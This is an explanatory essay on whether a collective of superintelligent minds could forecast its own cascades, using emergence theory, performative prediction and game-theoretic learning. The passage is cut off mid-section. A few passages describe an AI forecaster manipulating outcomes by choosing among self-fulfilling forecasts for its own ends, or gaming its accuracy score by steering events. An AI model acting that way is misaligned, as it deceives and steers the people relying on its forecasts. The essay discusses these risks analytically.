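# Can a collective of superintelligent minds anticipate the social dynamics it generates?

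## What it would mean for a society to foresee itself

Human societies produce rumours, fashions, bank runs and market crashes that nobody planned and few people saw coming. Each is an emergent phenomenon, a pattern of the whole society that arises from interaction and that no member intended or displays alone. Many are also cascades, sequences of decisions in which each member acts because others have acted. It is uncertain whether a society of superintelligent minds, each far beyond the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including forecasting, would see its own crashes in advance. It would if the surprise comes only from the limits of human minds, but no such society exists to observe. The evidence comes from mathematics, philosophical argument, and the behaviour of people, markets and present-day AI systems, and it only partly applies to a superintelligent society.

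The spread of false claims in small groups of AI agents illustrates the problem. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented 540 false claims and put each one to ten language models. Given only the claim, the models accepted between 0.0% and 9.1% of them. The researchers then built groups of six AI agents that could message one another, keep private memories, search a simulated web and publish articles on it, and they told one agent in each group to promote the claim. After ten rounds, the other five agents' acceptance rate was between 33.7% and 96.0%, depending on the model and on who could message whom. The model that reached 96.0% had accepted none of the claims when tested alone. In a further test on two of the smaller models, silencing the promoter halfway through changed acceptance by less than one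 percentage point. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) similarly reports that honest agents may keep relaying false evidence after the deceiver has left.

Some of that rise has little to do with society. The lone models had seen no fabricated articles, and false evidence misleads a single model too. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of false evidence from the effect of discussion. They showed a misleading passage to one, two or all of three agents, none of which meant to deceive anyone. They then compared a debate among the three with a majority vote over three independent answers given after the same exposure. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on moral questions it lowered accuracy by 7 to 12 percentage points because the misinformed agent persuaded peers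 who would otherwise have outvoted it. With a misinformed majority, debate usually helped. Whether discussion spreads or corrects an error therefore depends on more than the competence of the individual members.

### Predicting one's equals

J. Storrs Hall makes the most direct argument that greater intelligence would not help, in an essay for the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes work on emerging technologies. He disputes a science-fiction picture of superintelligent beings who foresee years ahead that a kitten will jog a barber's arm. He begins with quantum uncertainty and with chaos, the growth of tiny differences into large ones, and then turns to computers, which he considers especially hard to predict. By basic theorems of computer science, no general method can determine what a program will do without running it. A predictor with far more processing power than its target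 can run a copy of the target, but as the target's power approaches the predictor's, this stops working and surprises become more likely. The extreme case is a predictor that belongs to the world it predicts, because it must then predict a computer exactly as powerful as itself. Hall also imagines two identical chess programs. Each, on its turn, searches one move deeper than its opponent could a moment earlier, so neither can reliably predict the other's reply. He concludes that in a world of many superintellects, nobody will predict any detail on which they compete.

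That conclusion seems stronger than the argument supports. The theorem rules out a shortcut that works for every program, but shortcuts still exist for many particular programs, including some enormous ones. For example, a huge computer that only counts upwards is easy to predict. The restriction to competition also matters, because it suits markets, where traders profit by doing what others do not expect, better than rumours, where those who spread them mostly have no reason to outwit one another. The argument still supports a narrower but serious conclusion, that a mind cannot count on simulating its whole society faster than events unfold.

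Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a virtual world of intelligent software agents who cooperate and compete over resources. If their computing power stays fixed, he expects a history broadly like the human one, with inventions and fashions, and possibly "sudden phase transitions or collapses of the society". He gives no model for this and does not discuss whether the inhabitants would see a collapse coming. He does observe that if the computers speed up the whole virtual world uniformly, agents and surroundings alike, the inhabitants notice no change. This implies that a mind that is superior only because it is faster has no advantage in forecasting neighbours who are just as fast.

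### What "anticipate" covers

In December 1973, three high-school students on a train in Aichi Prefecture, Japan, were talking about jobs. One had an offer from the Toyokawa Shinkin Bank, and the others teased her that banks were dangerous, meaning they might be robbed. She asked a relative whether the bank was dangerous, the relative asked another, and within three days housewives in the town were telling each other that the bank was in trouble. Then a man who had not heard the rumor phoned from a cleaning shop to order a withdrawal of 1.2 million yen for an ordinary payment. The owner's wife overheard him, took it as proof that the rumor was true, withdrew 1.8 million yen herself and helped spread the news. Depositors withdrew about two billion yen in all.

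The oil crisis had made people anxious, a panic over toilet paper had broken out the month before, and a financial institution in a neighbouring city had failed seven years earlier. A sensible observer might have said that the risk of a run on some local bank was unusually high. That would have been a type forecast, which predicts that events of some kind will occur, and how often. An instance forecast predicts a particular event, in this case a two-billion-yen run on this bank that week. To make it, a forecaster would have had to know about the joke and the telephone call, and how the owner's wife would interpret it. Hall's argument is about instance forecasts and has almost no bearing on type forecasts.

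A forecaster that belongs to the society it forecasts also has to allow for the effects of its own conduct, unlike an outsider, which does not affect that society. The bank was an insider. To pay people faster, it returned their principal first and put off calculating the interest, and depositors took this as a sign that it could no longer pay interest.

Hutter also distinguishes insiders, who live through a virtual society's changes, from outsiders, who only observe them, but his outsiders are ordinary humans who think much more slowly than the society does. For a while they can record events and replay them in slow motion, with a growing lag. Later they can recover only coarse statistical properties. The society may even come to look like noise to them, because information in its most compressed form is indistinguishable from randomness. If intelligence has a ceiling and humans are not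 far below it, which Hutter thinks unlikely, they could replay the record and grasp what is happening for as long as their recording technology kept up. His outsiders are thus badly placed to make instance forecasts, though coarse statistics may be enough for some type forecasts. Hutter's pessimism does not apply to an outsider more capable than the society.

Prediction is also different from understanding and steering. Within days of the run, the police had traced the rumour back to the train and published its route, so they understood an event well that nobody had predicted. The Bank of Japan sent cash, and staff stacked it a metre high in front of the vault. Depositors began to calm down, though no one had forecast when the run would end. A society might therefore keep its crashes small even if it is very bad at forecasting particular instances, and it might also predict a crash correctly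 but have no way to stop it.

### Weak and strong emergence

Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it do not follow, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He finds one clear case, consciousness, and thinks that someone who knew every physical fact and every fact about consciousness could deduce all other facts, including those of economics. Deducing an economic crash this way would not be forecasting it, because the known facts would already include facts about the future. A forecaster has only the laws and the present state. Chalmers grants that some high-level facts might not follow from these, but knows of no compelling evidence for this outside consciousness.

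Nothing about the Toyokawa bank run suggests that bank runs are strongly emergent, since every step was something a particular person heard, misheard or did. If they were strongly emergent, no mind or collective of minds, however intelligent, could work them out from the conduct of depositors.

The kind of emergence that matters here is weak emergence. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines a large-scale state of a system as weakly emergent when one can derive it from the starting conditions and the rules that govern the parts, but only by simulation, which means working through the rules step by step. Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. One starting pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, takes 1,103 steps to settle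 down, and as far as anyone knows, the only way to find that out is to run it. Bedau argues that even an ideal calculator would have to simulate, though it would finish far sooner.

The same game also has regularities. A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid. In general, the only way to tell whether a particular random start will soon produce one is to run it. But anyone who runs many random starts learns that most of them do, and can use the measured proportion to forecast how often new random starts will.

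Bedau intends his definition to describe systems themselves, regardless of who observes them. Some philosophers, among them Wilson (2013) as cited in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, object that a definition based on what one can derive can only be about knowledge. Chalmers's view is closer to theirs. He defines weak emergence by unexpectedness and, in an older note attached to the same essay, calls emergence a psychological property that depends partly on how hard an observer finds the deduction. If emergence is relative to the observer, a more intelligent society will find less of its own behaviour emergent, whereas on Bedau's account the same phenomena remain emergent and the society only simulates them faster. Which account fits a given rumour depends on whether there is a shortcut to predicting its outcome, which philosophy alone cannot establish.

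### Where unanticipated consequences come from

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave five reasons why actions have results that nobody foresaw. More intelligence would affect some of these far more than others.

Merton's category of ignorance included more than missing facts. The same act can have a range of outcomes in similar circumstances, and finding out more takes time and energy that people need for other things. A superintelligent mind would know more and learn faster. But in a society of such minds, much of what there is to know concerns the other minds, so superintelligence might do little to reduce their ignorance of one another, even if it greatly reduced their ignorance of things like the weather.

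Error looks like the source that intelligence should reduce most. In Merton's typical case, people assume out of habit that what worked before will work again. But even for error, the evidence from current AI is mixed. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, average acceptance of the false claims rose from 85.0% to 94.5% as models of one family grew from 8 billion to 32 billion parameters, and was still 91.2% in the largest model of that family. The researchers suggest that broader knowledge may give an agent more ways to fit a false claim into what it already believes. Some models from other families had much lower acceptance (39.9% for Claude Opus 5, 50.4% for GPT-5.5), so the experiment shows only that size by itself gave no reliable protection. None of these models is close to superintelligent.

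Merton's third source is what he called the "imperious immediacy of interest," in which someone wants the immediate result so badly that they never consider the later ones. Intelligence makes it easier to consider later results but doesn't weaken the desire for the immediate one. A trader who foresees a crash may keep buying in the hope of selling first, and the crash still happens.

Basic values work in a similar way. Merton meant people who act because a value requires it, whatever the consequences. His example was the Protestant ethic, whose hard work and thrift produced wealth that then eroded its asceticism. Online pile-ons may be another example. In a pile-on, many people separately rebuke one target, and the total is more than each of them would think fair. If they all do so because a norm requires it, more intelligent participants with the same norm could produce the same pile-on,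 perhaps while knowing its size.

The last case is a public prediction that changes what it predicts. Marx's forecast of growing misery, for example, helped to spur workers to organise, which slowed the trend. A society whose members read predictions more closely might well react more strongly.

### Does it take a larger mind?

One response, which we can call the larger-mind claim, is that only a mind more complex than a society's members can understand that society's dynamics. Its best-known precursor is Friedrich Hayek's argument that no mind can fully explain something as complex as itself. The claim has at least three readings, some much more plausible than others.

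The claim that a society cannot understand itself may be about storage. On this reading, understanding a society means holding the state of every member, and a thousand minds do not fit inside one of the same size. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it is doubtful that understanding requires the whole state. A person can know what proportion of random starts in the Game of Life produce gliders without remembering a single grid. Scientists rely on this sort of coarse-graining, which describes a system by a few summary quantities instead of the state of every part.

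Or it may be a claim about instances: only a larger mind could predict which event will happen, when, and how large it will be. Hall's argument is the best support for this reading. But a larger mind might not be enough. If Bedau is right, it would still have to simulate the society, and the simulation would help only if it ran faster than the society and started from an accurate picture of it. Hall doubts that the mind could get such a picture, because nobody can measure the initial conditions of any large part of the world very precisely, and markets and politics amplify small differences.

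On the boldest reading, members cannot grasp why their society behaves as it does, even afterwards and in outline. The Toyokawa bank run counts against this, because newspaper readers could follow the whole chain of hearsay once the police had laid it out. Bedau makes the related point that a full simulation can be too detailed for anyone to survey and can hide a simpler explanation at the level of the whole. But one well-documented bank run is weak evidence about superintelligent minds, whose cascades might have no short explanation. It is also unclear whether the society could itself serve as the larger mind. Hutter notes that ant colonies and beehives seem more intelligent than their individual members, but he doubts that this scales without limit and sees no clear positive correlation between the number of individuals who take part in a decision and the intelligence of the result.

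## Theory: forecasts that the society reads and reacts to

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because publishing one with enough authority would set off economic activity that changed the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the problem, opens with his argument and then turns to a distinction that economists drew in the 1950s between private forecasts, which have no effect on events, and public forecasts, which the society reads and can react to.

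People's reaction to a forecast can make it wrong, in which case it is self-defeating, or right, in which case it is self-fulfilling. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a self-defeating forecast, in which a prediction that a disease will spread prompts drastic public-health measures and afterwards looks mistaken. The talk of trouble at the Toyokawa bank was self-fulfilling, because the trouble consisted of the withdrawals that the talk set off.

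### When a published forecast can still be right

Suppose a forecaster whom everybody reads announces that a share F of the society will join a coming pile-on, and a share g(F) then joins. Let g(F) = 0.6 − 0.5F, which would fit a society where some members hold back if they expect many others to join. Suppose also that 60% would join if the forecaster published nothing. A private forecast of 0.6 is then correct, but publishing it makes it false, because only g(0.6) = 0.3 of the society then joins.

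A forecaster who knows g can solve F = 0.6 − 0.5F, which gives F = 0.4. This is a fixed point, meaning a forecast that comes true after it is published and people react to it. It is correct even though the outcome would not have been 40% if no forecast had been published.

Fixed points exist far more often than Morgenstern supposed. Grunberg and Modigliani showed this for market prices in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon showed it the same year for election polls, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate (the bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (the underdog effect). Both results assume that the outcome has upper and lower limits and depends continuously on the forecast, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

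The share of the society that joins a pile-on, g(F), must lie between 0 and 1, so g(F) − F is at least zero when F = 0 and at most zero when F = 1. If g is continuous, g(F) − F must therefore equal zero for some F in that range, which means g(F) = F. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for forecasts of several quantities at once.

The theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but doesn't help the forecaster find it, so Grunberg and Modigliani seem too optimistic in concluding that the main difficulty in social forecasting is getting the private forecast right. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster must know the whole reaction, including how far people believe the forecast. If only half the members in the example took notice of the forecast, g(F) would be 0.6 − 0.25F and the fixed point would be 0.48.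 A forecaster who published 0.4, thinking that everyone was listening, would see 50% join. A superintelligent forecaster could presumably estimate g much better than a human could, but its credibility would depend on the other members and might change each time a forecast proved right or wrong.

The forecaster could instead use trial and error, publishing the size of the last pile-on as the forecast for the next. In the original example, a first forecast of 0.6 leads to pile-ons of size 0.3, 0.45, 0.375, 0.4125 and so on, approaching 0.4. The sizes converge because a change in the forecast changes the outcome by only half as much. If the outcome changed by more than the forecast did, each correction would overshoot further than the last. Trial and error also requires a series of similar pile-ons and a society that reacts the same way each time.

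Palacio-Vera's own model drops that last assumption and lets members revise their expectations after each error. Some are "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam. Others are "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. If a significant proportion are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how many people believe it. If all are trackers, a forecast that everyone believes can be correct even where no correct private forecast was possible, because their belief causes the event. How well a society can publicly forecast its pile-ons may therefore depend less on its members' intelligence than on whether they tend to join crowds or avoid them.

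### Where no single number is right

Now let g be 0.7 for every forecast below 0.5 and 0.2 for every other forecast. No published forecast is right, because any forecast below 0.5 brings out 70% of the society and any other brings out only 20%. A forecaster who corrects each error by publishing the last turnout as the next forecast will alternate between 0.7 and 0.2 forever. The least inaccurate forecast is just under 0.5, which still misses by a little over 0.2.

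Researchers disagree about how often real reactions jump like this. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that several challenges to the mathematics of the 1954 theorem have failed, but that some critics, citing Henshel (1995), think the theorem rarely applies because continuous reactions are so unrealistic. Jumps do occur where people act on a cutoff. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) give the example of schools that offer extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set level. In data from Wisconsin, the actual chance of graduating jumped at that level.

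Cutoffs do little harm if they differ from member to member. If each member holds back above a slightly different forecast, g falls by one member at a time, and some published forecast is right to within one member. A large drop requires many members with the same cutoff. Humans vary a good deal, but superintelligent minds might be near-copies of one another. In that case, greater variety would restore the fixed point, but greater intelligence would not. Upward jumps in g are harmless too. If a larger forecast never makes the pile-on smaller, the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees a fixed point however much g jumps, because it relies on order rather than on continuity, as Brouwer's theorem does.

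Markets can lack a correct public forecast for a different reason. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, examined Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a general model of exchange under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. This is a problem for superintelligent forecasters, since much of their advantage would presumably come from using more data.

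### Several right numbers

In a third society, members join mainly because they expect many others to, and g(F) = F²(3 − 2F). Setting g(F) equal to F gives F(2F − 1)(F − 1) = 0, so forecasts of 0 (nobody joins), 0.5 and 1 (everybody joins) are all self-fulfilling. The middle one is unstable because forecasts near 0.5 produce outcomes further from it. Publishing 0.55 produces 0.57, and publishing 0.45 produces 0.43. Even a forecaster who knows g perfectly cannot work out from it which of the three to publish. Each would look equally good on its record, so the forecaster chooses the outcome as much as it foresees it.

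*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes a founder who asks an AI forecaster how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. If the AI announces a probability of 0.1, that becomes the correct probability, and the same is true of 0.9. Heitzig accepts that the forecast influences the outcome, since people consult a forecaster to help them decide what to do, but worries that a capable system could learn to exploit the choice between self-fulfilling forecasts for its own ends, such as a preference for worlds that are easier to predict.

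In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues trace the bandwagon effect among voters to quick rules of thumb, and the underdog effect to concerns about fairness. If pile-ons work the same way, minds that rely less on rules of thumb would follow the crowd less, and fewer of their pile-ons would have several fixed points. Their sense of fairness could still make forecasts self-defeating. But voting is different from joining a pile-on, and people sometimes follow the crowd after careful thought. For example, a depositor who expects everyone else to withdraw has a good reason to withdraw as well.

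### Ways round the reaction

A forecaster who only observes can avoid influencing the outcome by keeping the forecast private. But a forecast that nobody acts on cannot help prevent anything, and one that even a few powerful people act on may change the outcome. Heitzig makes a related objection to the proposal that people ask an AI forecaster what would happen if nobody learned its answer, because anyone who reads the answer is no longer in the world it describes. Secrecy also achieves little if other members of the society can work out the same forecast themselves.

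A conditional forecast is more promising. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) defines it as a set of forecasts, one for each value of another variable. Climate scientists make one when they forecast temperatures under several air pollution scenarios. For a pile-on, the forecaster might publish two predicted sizes, one with early intervention by moderators and one without. This removes the problem only if the forecast affects the pile-on through the moderators alone. If members also read the numbers and hold back, each conditional forecast changes the outcome it predicts. Even if they don't, nobody can check the forecast for the case that did not happen.

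Publishing a probability doesn't avoid the problem either, because the published probability can change the true one. In an example from Perdomo (2025), *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, the true probability of an event is p + 0.01 if the published probability p is 0.5 or less, and p − 0.01 if p is above 0.5. Every published probability is therefore wrong, but only by one percentage point. Grofman (1974), in *Rational choice models and self-fulfilling and self-defeating prophecies*, argues that if people maximise expected utility, a model can allow for both kinds of prophecy and still predict their actions probabilistically. That might help a forecaster work out g, but it doesn't guarantee that g has a fixed point.

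Probabilities also raise an incentive problem. A forecaster scored on accuracy can gain by describing the outcome better or by making it more predictable, as a comment on the Alignment Forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* points out. The usual scoring rules reward honesty only when forecasts cannot make the outcome more predictable.

Perdomo handles the missing fixed point by randomising the forecast. In his example, a forecaster who publishes 0.5 half the time and a very slightly higher number the other half is right on average. Randomising also works for the pile-on whose size drops from 0.7 to 0.2. If the forecaster publishes a number just under 0.5 60% of the time and exactly 0.5 otherwise, the average pile-on involves half the society, which matches the average forecast.

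That is a good type forecast for a long series of pile-ons, but it is wrong every time as an instance forecast, because each pile-on involves either 70% or 20%, never about 50%. Attentive readers would also notice that a number just under 0.5 always precedes a large pile-on. They might then treat it as a forecast of 0.7 and hold back, which would change g. Perdomo's guarantee covers tests that vary continuously with the published number. Such tests barely distinguish 0.5 from its closest neighbours, but superintelligent readers could easily tell them apart.

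Heitzig proposes that the forecaster publish a set of numbers, chosen by a rule fixed in advance. Readers may adopt any part of the set as their own forecast. The set must contain exactly the outcomes that could then result, and the forecaster must publish the smallest such set. For simple questions, under a mild assumption, this set is a range from the outcome without a forecast to the self-fulfilling value that a forecaster reaches by starting at that outcome and repeatedly correcting its forecast.

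In the society with three fixed points, suppose that 30% would join if nobody published anything. The corrections then go from 0.3 to 0.22 to 0.12 and on down to 0, so the forecaster would publish the range from 0 to 0.3. If 60% would join, it would publish the range from 0.6 to 1. Both ranges are informative, and the forecaster has no choice to make. But it must know how the society would react to every possible set, which is far more than knowing g.

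Ranges can also fail when the forecaster must learn the reaction from data. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) constructs two reactions so similar that the data cannot reliably distinguish them, although one has its fixed point near 0 and the other near 1. No method can then produce ranges that are both reliable and informative under both reactions. In a simulation with samples of 5,000 or more, over 99.7% of the published ranges covered every possible outcome. This is a worst case, because the construction makes the two reactions more alike as the sample grows, but a superintelligent mind with the same data and no other knowledge of the reaction would face the same limit.

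### Stable and optimal forecasts

Machine-learning researchers took up these questions after *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) separated two standards for a forecast that affects its own subject. A forecast is stable if, given the outcomes it produced, no other forecast would have been more accurate. It is optimal if issuing a different forecast, which might have changed the outcomes, would not have led to a lower error. A forecast can meet either standard without meeting the other.

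Perdomo's example shows that a stable forecast can be much less accurate than an optimal one. When the forecaster mixes 0.5 with a number just above it, the event happens about half the time, and no other forecast would have fitted that record better, so the mixture is stable. But its average squared error is about 0.25, the worst that any forecast could do in this example. Publishing 0 would make the event happen 1% of the time, and publishing 1 would make it happen 99% of the time, so either forecast would have an average squared error of only 0.01. Both are optimal because they make the event almost impossible or almost certain. They earn the forecaster the same score, even though the choice between them would matter a great deal to the society if the event were a market crash.

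Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this second route to accuracy steering, as opposed to learning. They compare stable forecasts to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the error of a stable forecast can exceed that of the optimal forecast by an arbitrarily large amount, even when the optimal forecast is easy to compute. A society could therefore be badly informed even though its forecaster has no visible reason to change its forecasts.

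Stability is much easier to check than optimality. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026), a forecaster can test whether its forecast is stable using only the outcomes that followed it. To confirm that the forecast is optimal, the forecaster must compare those outcomes with the consequences of every other possible forecast. A society has only one history, so the forecaster would need either a very good model of the society or a way to hold trial runs of it.

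A stable forecast can be hard to find even when one exists. If the forecast is a single number and the forecaster knows g, which is continuous, it can easily find a fixed point by repeatedly halving an interval that must contain one. For forecasts of many linked quantities, Farina and Perdomo report that finding a single stable forecast can be PPAD-hard when reactions are strong, meaning at least as hard as a class of problems that always have solutions but have no known efficient general method. More computing power would help a superintelligent mind with such problems, but perhaps only up to a modest size.

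Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by randomising. They start with any learning procedure whose average error becomes about as low as that of the best single forecast in hindsight. They prove that a random draw from all the forecasts the procedure has published is approximately stable, and becomes more so the longer the procedure runs. They assume nothing about how the population reacts, and a version of the proof holds even if people react to the whole history of forecasts.

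The guarantee covers only average accuracy, so it does not make any particular pile-on foreseeable. The forecaster also learns in public, so each early forecast affects the society while it is still wrong. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) tries to reduce the number of forecasts needed for this learning, which matters most for events as rare as large crashes.

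### Ideas that nobody has had yet

Karl Popper's objection to social forecasting is about events that depend on ideas nobody has had yet. In the cases so far, the forecaster knew what kind of event was coming and had to estimate its size or likelihood. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper claimed to have shown "for strictly logical reasons" that we cannot predict the future course of human history (quoted in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*). He was arguing against the belief, held by Marxists among others, that scientific laws allow us to make such predictions.

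The argument's premise is that history depends partly on what people come to know. A society cannot know today what it will first learn tomorrow, because it would then have learned it already. So it cannot predict the parts of its history that depend on that new knowledge. The argument does not depend on how intelligent the society is, so it also applies to superintelligent minds. It does not apply to an outsider who already has the knowledge.

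Popper's reasoning about scientific discoveries seems to apply only partly to new slogans. Anyone who forecasts the exact wording of next month's most popular slogan has already coined it, and publishing the forecast would release the slogan early. But a slogan, unlike a scientific discovery, usually consists of familiar words, so a forecaster could list every possible four-word slogan in advance. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10¹⁶ of them, and the successful one would be on the list. To pick it out, the forecaster would have to predict how the members will react, which Popper's logic does not rule out.

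Another reply is that people may be able to predict the effects of new ideas without predicting their content. A version of this reply predates Popper's book. *Philosophy and Ideology* (Jordan, 1963) recounts that the Soviet theorist Nikolai Bukharin held that Marxists could foresee the direction of social change but not its timing, because they did not know how fast social processes moved. Bukharin was relying on a supposed law of history, which is what Popper rejected. A type forecast requires much less. Someone who has watched thousands of slogans spread could estimate how many new ones will reach a tenth of the society next month without being able to predict their wording.

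This reply works as long as the effects of new ideas do not depend much on their content. It works badly for an idea that changes how the society reacts, such as an easy new way to check claims, which might end whole classes of rumour, or a slogan that makes people ashamed of joining pile-ons. Such an idea changes g, so the old frequencies may no longer hold. A superintelligent society would probably have such ideas more often than we do, so its records would go out of date sooner. It could also try to forecast how often such ideas arrive, but it would have far fewer cases to learn from.

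## Theory: equally capable minds predicting one another

Every member of a society of superintelligent minds would make forecasts, and these would affect events even if nobody published them. Suppose two members, Ann and Bea, have to act at the same moment. Each one's best action depends on what she thinks the other will do, so Ann's model of Bea has to include Bea's model of Ann, which includes Ann's model of Bea, and so on.

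Running the other mind as a program does not end this regress. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that if both players try it, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and neither simulation ever finishes. Faster hardware does not help, because the simulation has no last step. Game theorists usually avoid the regress by assuming a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own. But it is not obvious why players who start out knowing nothing about one another would reach one.

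### Matching pennies

The simplest case is the game of matching pennies. Ann and Bea each show one side of a penny. Ann wins a dollar from Bea if the sides match and loses a dollar to her if they differ. If Ann thinks Bea will show heads with probability q, then heads earns Ann 2q − 1 dollars on average and tails earns her 1 − 2q. She should show heads if q is above one half and tails if it is below, and she has no preference if it is one half. Bea reasons the same way, except that she wants the sides to differ. In the only equilibrium, both choose heads or tails at random with equal probability, since either player could exploit any other pattern in the opponent's play.

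In equilibrium, any forecast of Bea's next penny has a one in two chance of being right, however intelligent the forecaster. Over 10,000 rounds, though, Bea will show heads about 5,000 times, and in roughly 95% of such runs the count will be within 100 of that. More intelligence would therefore improve neither instance forecasts, which are no better than chance, nor type forecasts, which are already nearly perfect. More intelligent players might even be harder to predict. People are poor at producing random sequences, so a good forecaster can beat them, but a superintelligent mind could presumably use a physical source of randomness.

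The physicist David Wolpert proved a more general limit in *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008). His "inference device" is anything that someone can set up to answer yes-or-no questions about the world, such as a computer or a scientist with instruments. One device can infer another's answer if, for each question about that answer, some set-up guarantees a correct reply. Two devices cannot each infer the other's answer if any set-up of one can occur alongside any set-up of the other. If they could, some set-up of the first would guarantee that its answer matches the second's. Some set-up of the second, for the question "is the first device's answer no?", would guarantee that its answer is the opposite of the first's. With both set-ups in place, the two answers would have to be both the same and opposite, which is impossible.

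The proof does not depend on speed, memory or intelligence, so it would also hold for superintelligent minds. But it does not rule out one of the devices inferring the other. Both may also be right about each other in every situation that actually arises, like two drivers who each expect the other to keep to the right. And both may be able to infer some third quantity, such as the average behaviour of their society.

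### Learning from a grain of truth

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) contains the most encouraging theorem in this area. Its players repeat the same game forever, see every past action and know their own payoffs. Each starts with a probability distribution over the others' strategies (complete rules for what to do after any history), updates it by Bayes' rule, and chooses whatever maximises expected payoff, with later payoffs counting for less. The theorem requires every player's initial beliefs to give some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use, a condition known as a grain of truth. Under these conditions, every player learns in the long run to predict the course of play, which comes to resemble that of a Nash equilibrium.

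The reason is easiest to see with an opponent who never randomises. Suppose Ann initially gives Bea's true strategy a probability of one in a million. However long they play, the probabilities Ann assigns to the moves Bea actually makes must multiply to at least one in a million. Each time Ann gives Bea's actual move a probability of one half or less, the product at least halves, so this can happen at most 19 times.

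The players learn the right probabilities, so in matching pennies Ann would learn only that Bea is equally likely to choose heads or tails. The theorem also covers only the play that occurs. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, notes that players can predict the course of play accurately and still hold false beliefs about what would happen if someone deviated from it. A society that had never had a crash could therefore predict its ordinary life very well but badly misjudge how its members would behave in one.

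### Why the grain of truth is hard to get

A player cannot guarantee good predictions by considering every possible strategy. There are uncountably many, and Nachbar gives a short argument that no forecasting method can predict them all. For any method, there is an opponent who shows tails whenever the method gives heads a probability of at least one half, and heads otherwise. The method's probability is then off by at least one half in every round. So players can only hope to predict a smaller set of strategies, and the strategies they actually choose must belong to that set.

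His example is a version of matching pennies in which each player thinks the other is either always showing heads, always showing tails, or choosing at random with equal probabilities. Ann's best response is to watch what Bea does and then match it, while Bea's is to watch Ann and mismatch. Neither strategy is among the three they consider possible. Suppose both show heads in the first round. Ann may then settle on heads, expecting more heads from Bea, while Bea settles on tails. Ann loses every round from then on. Because Bea has now shown both sides, Ann wrongly concludes that Bea is choosing at random, even though she updates her beliefs perfectly. That conclusion gives her no reason to change, and she holds it forever.

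Adding more complicated strategies to the list does not help, because the best response becomes more complicated too. Suppose the list is neutral, which means, among other things, that it treats both players alike and includes trivial variants of every strategy on it, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. If Ann's best response is a deterministic strategy on the list, then Bea's list includes the strategy that works out what Ann will do and shows the opposite side. If Ann could learn to predict that strategy, she would see that she was going to lose every round and would do better by choosing at random. So either she cannot learn to predict it or her strategy was not a best response. Allowing randomised strategies does not solve the problem, because a randomised strategy can be optimal only if every deterministic strategy it mixes is also optimal.

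Nachbar proves this for matching pennies and several other games however much the players care about the future, and for a much wider class of two-player games if they care little enough about it. Nachbar (1997), the published version, concludes that in many games each player will choose a strategy that the opponent was certain would not be played. He later generalised the result in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003). He claims only that cautious beliefs and optimal play cannot guarantee successful prediction, not that prediction must fail. He argues that some naivety is unavoidable because there is a paradox in the strong form of the intuitive principle that I should consider possible for my opponent whatever is optimal for me.

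Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players need to be able to learn only the optimal strategies, not every strategy on the list. He shows that, under this weaker requirement, rational players can learn an equilibrium in an important class of games that includes coordination games, in which players gain by acting alike. Bank runs and fashions are more like coordination games than matching pennies, so equally capable minds may find it easier to predict one another in a bank run than in a trading contest.

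### Rational players who never learn

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reached a negative result without restricting what the players believe or how they learn. They changed the prizes in matching pennies. If Ann and Bea both show heads, Bea buys Ann an ice-cream cone, and if both show tails, Bea buys her a milkshake. If Ann shows heads and Bea shows tails, Ann buys Bea a coke, and if Ann shows tails and Bea shows heads, Ann buys her a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes these things.

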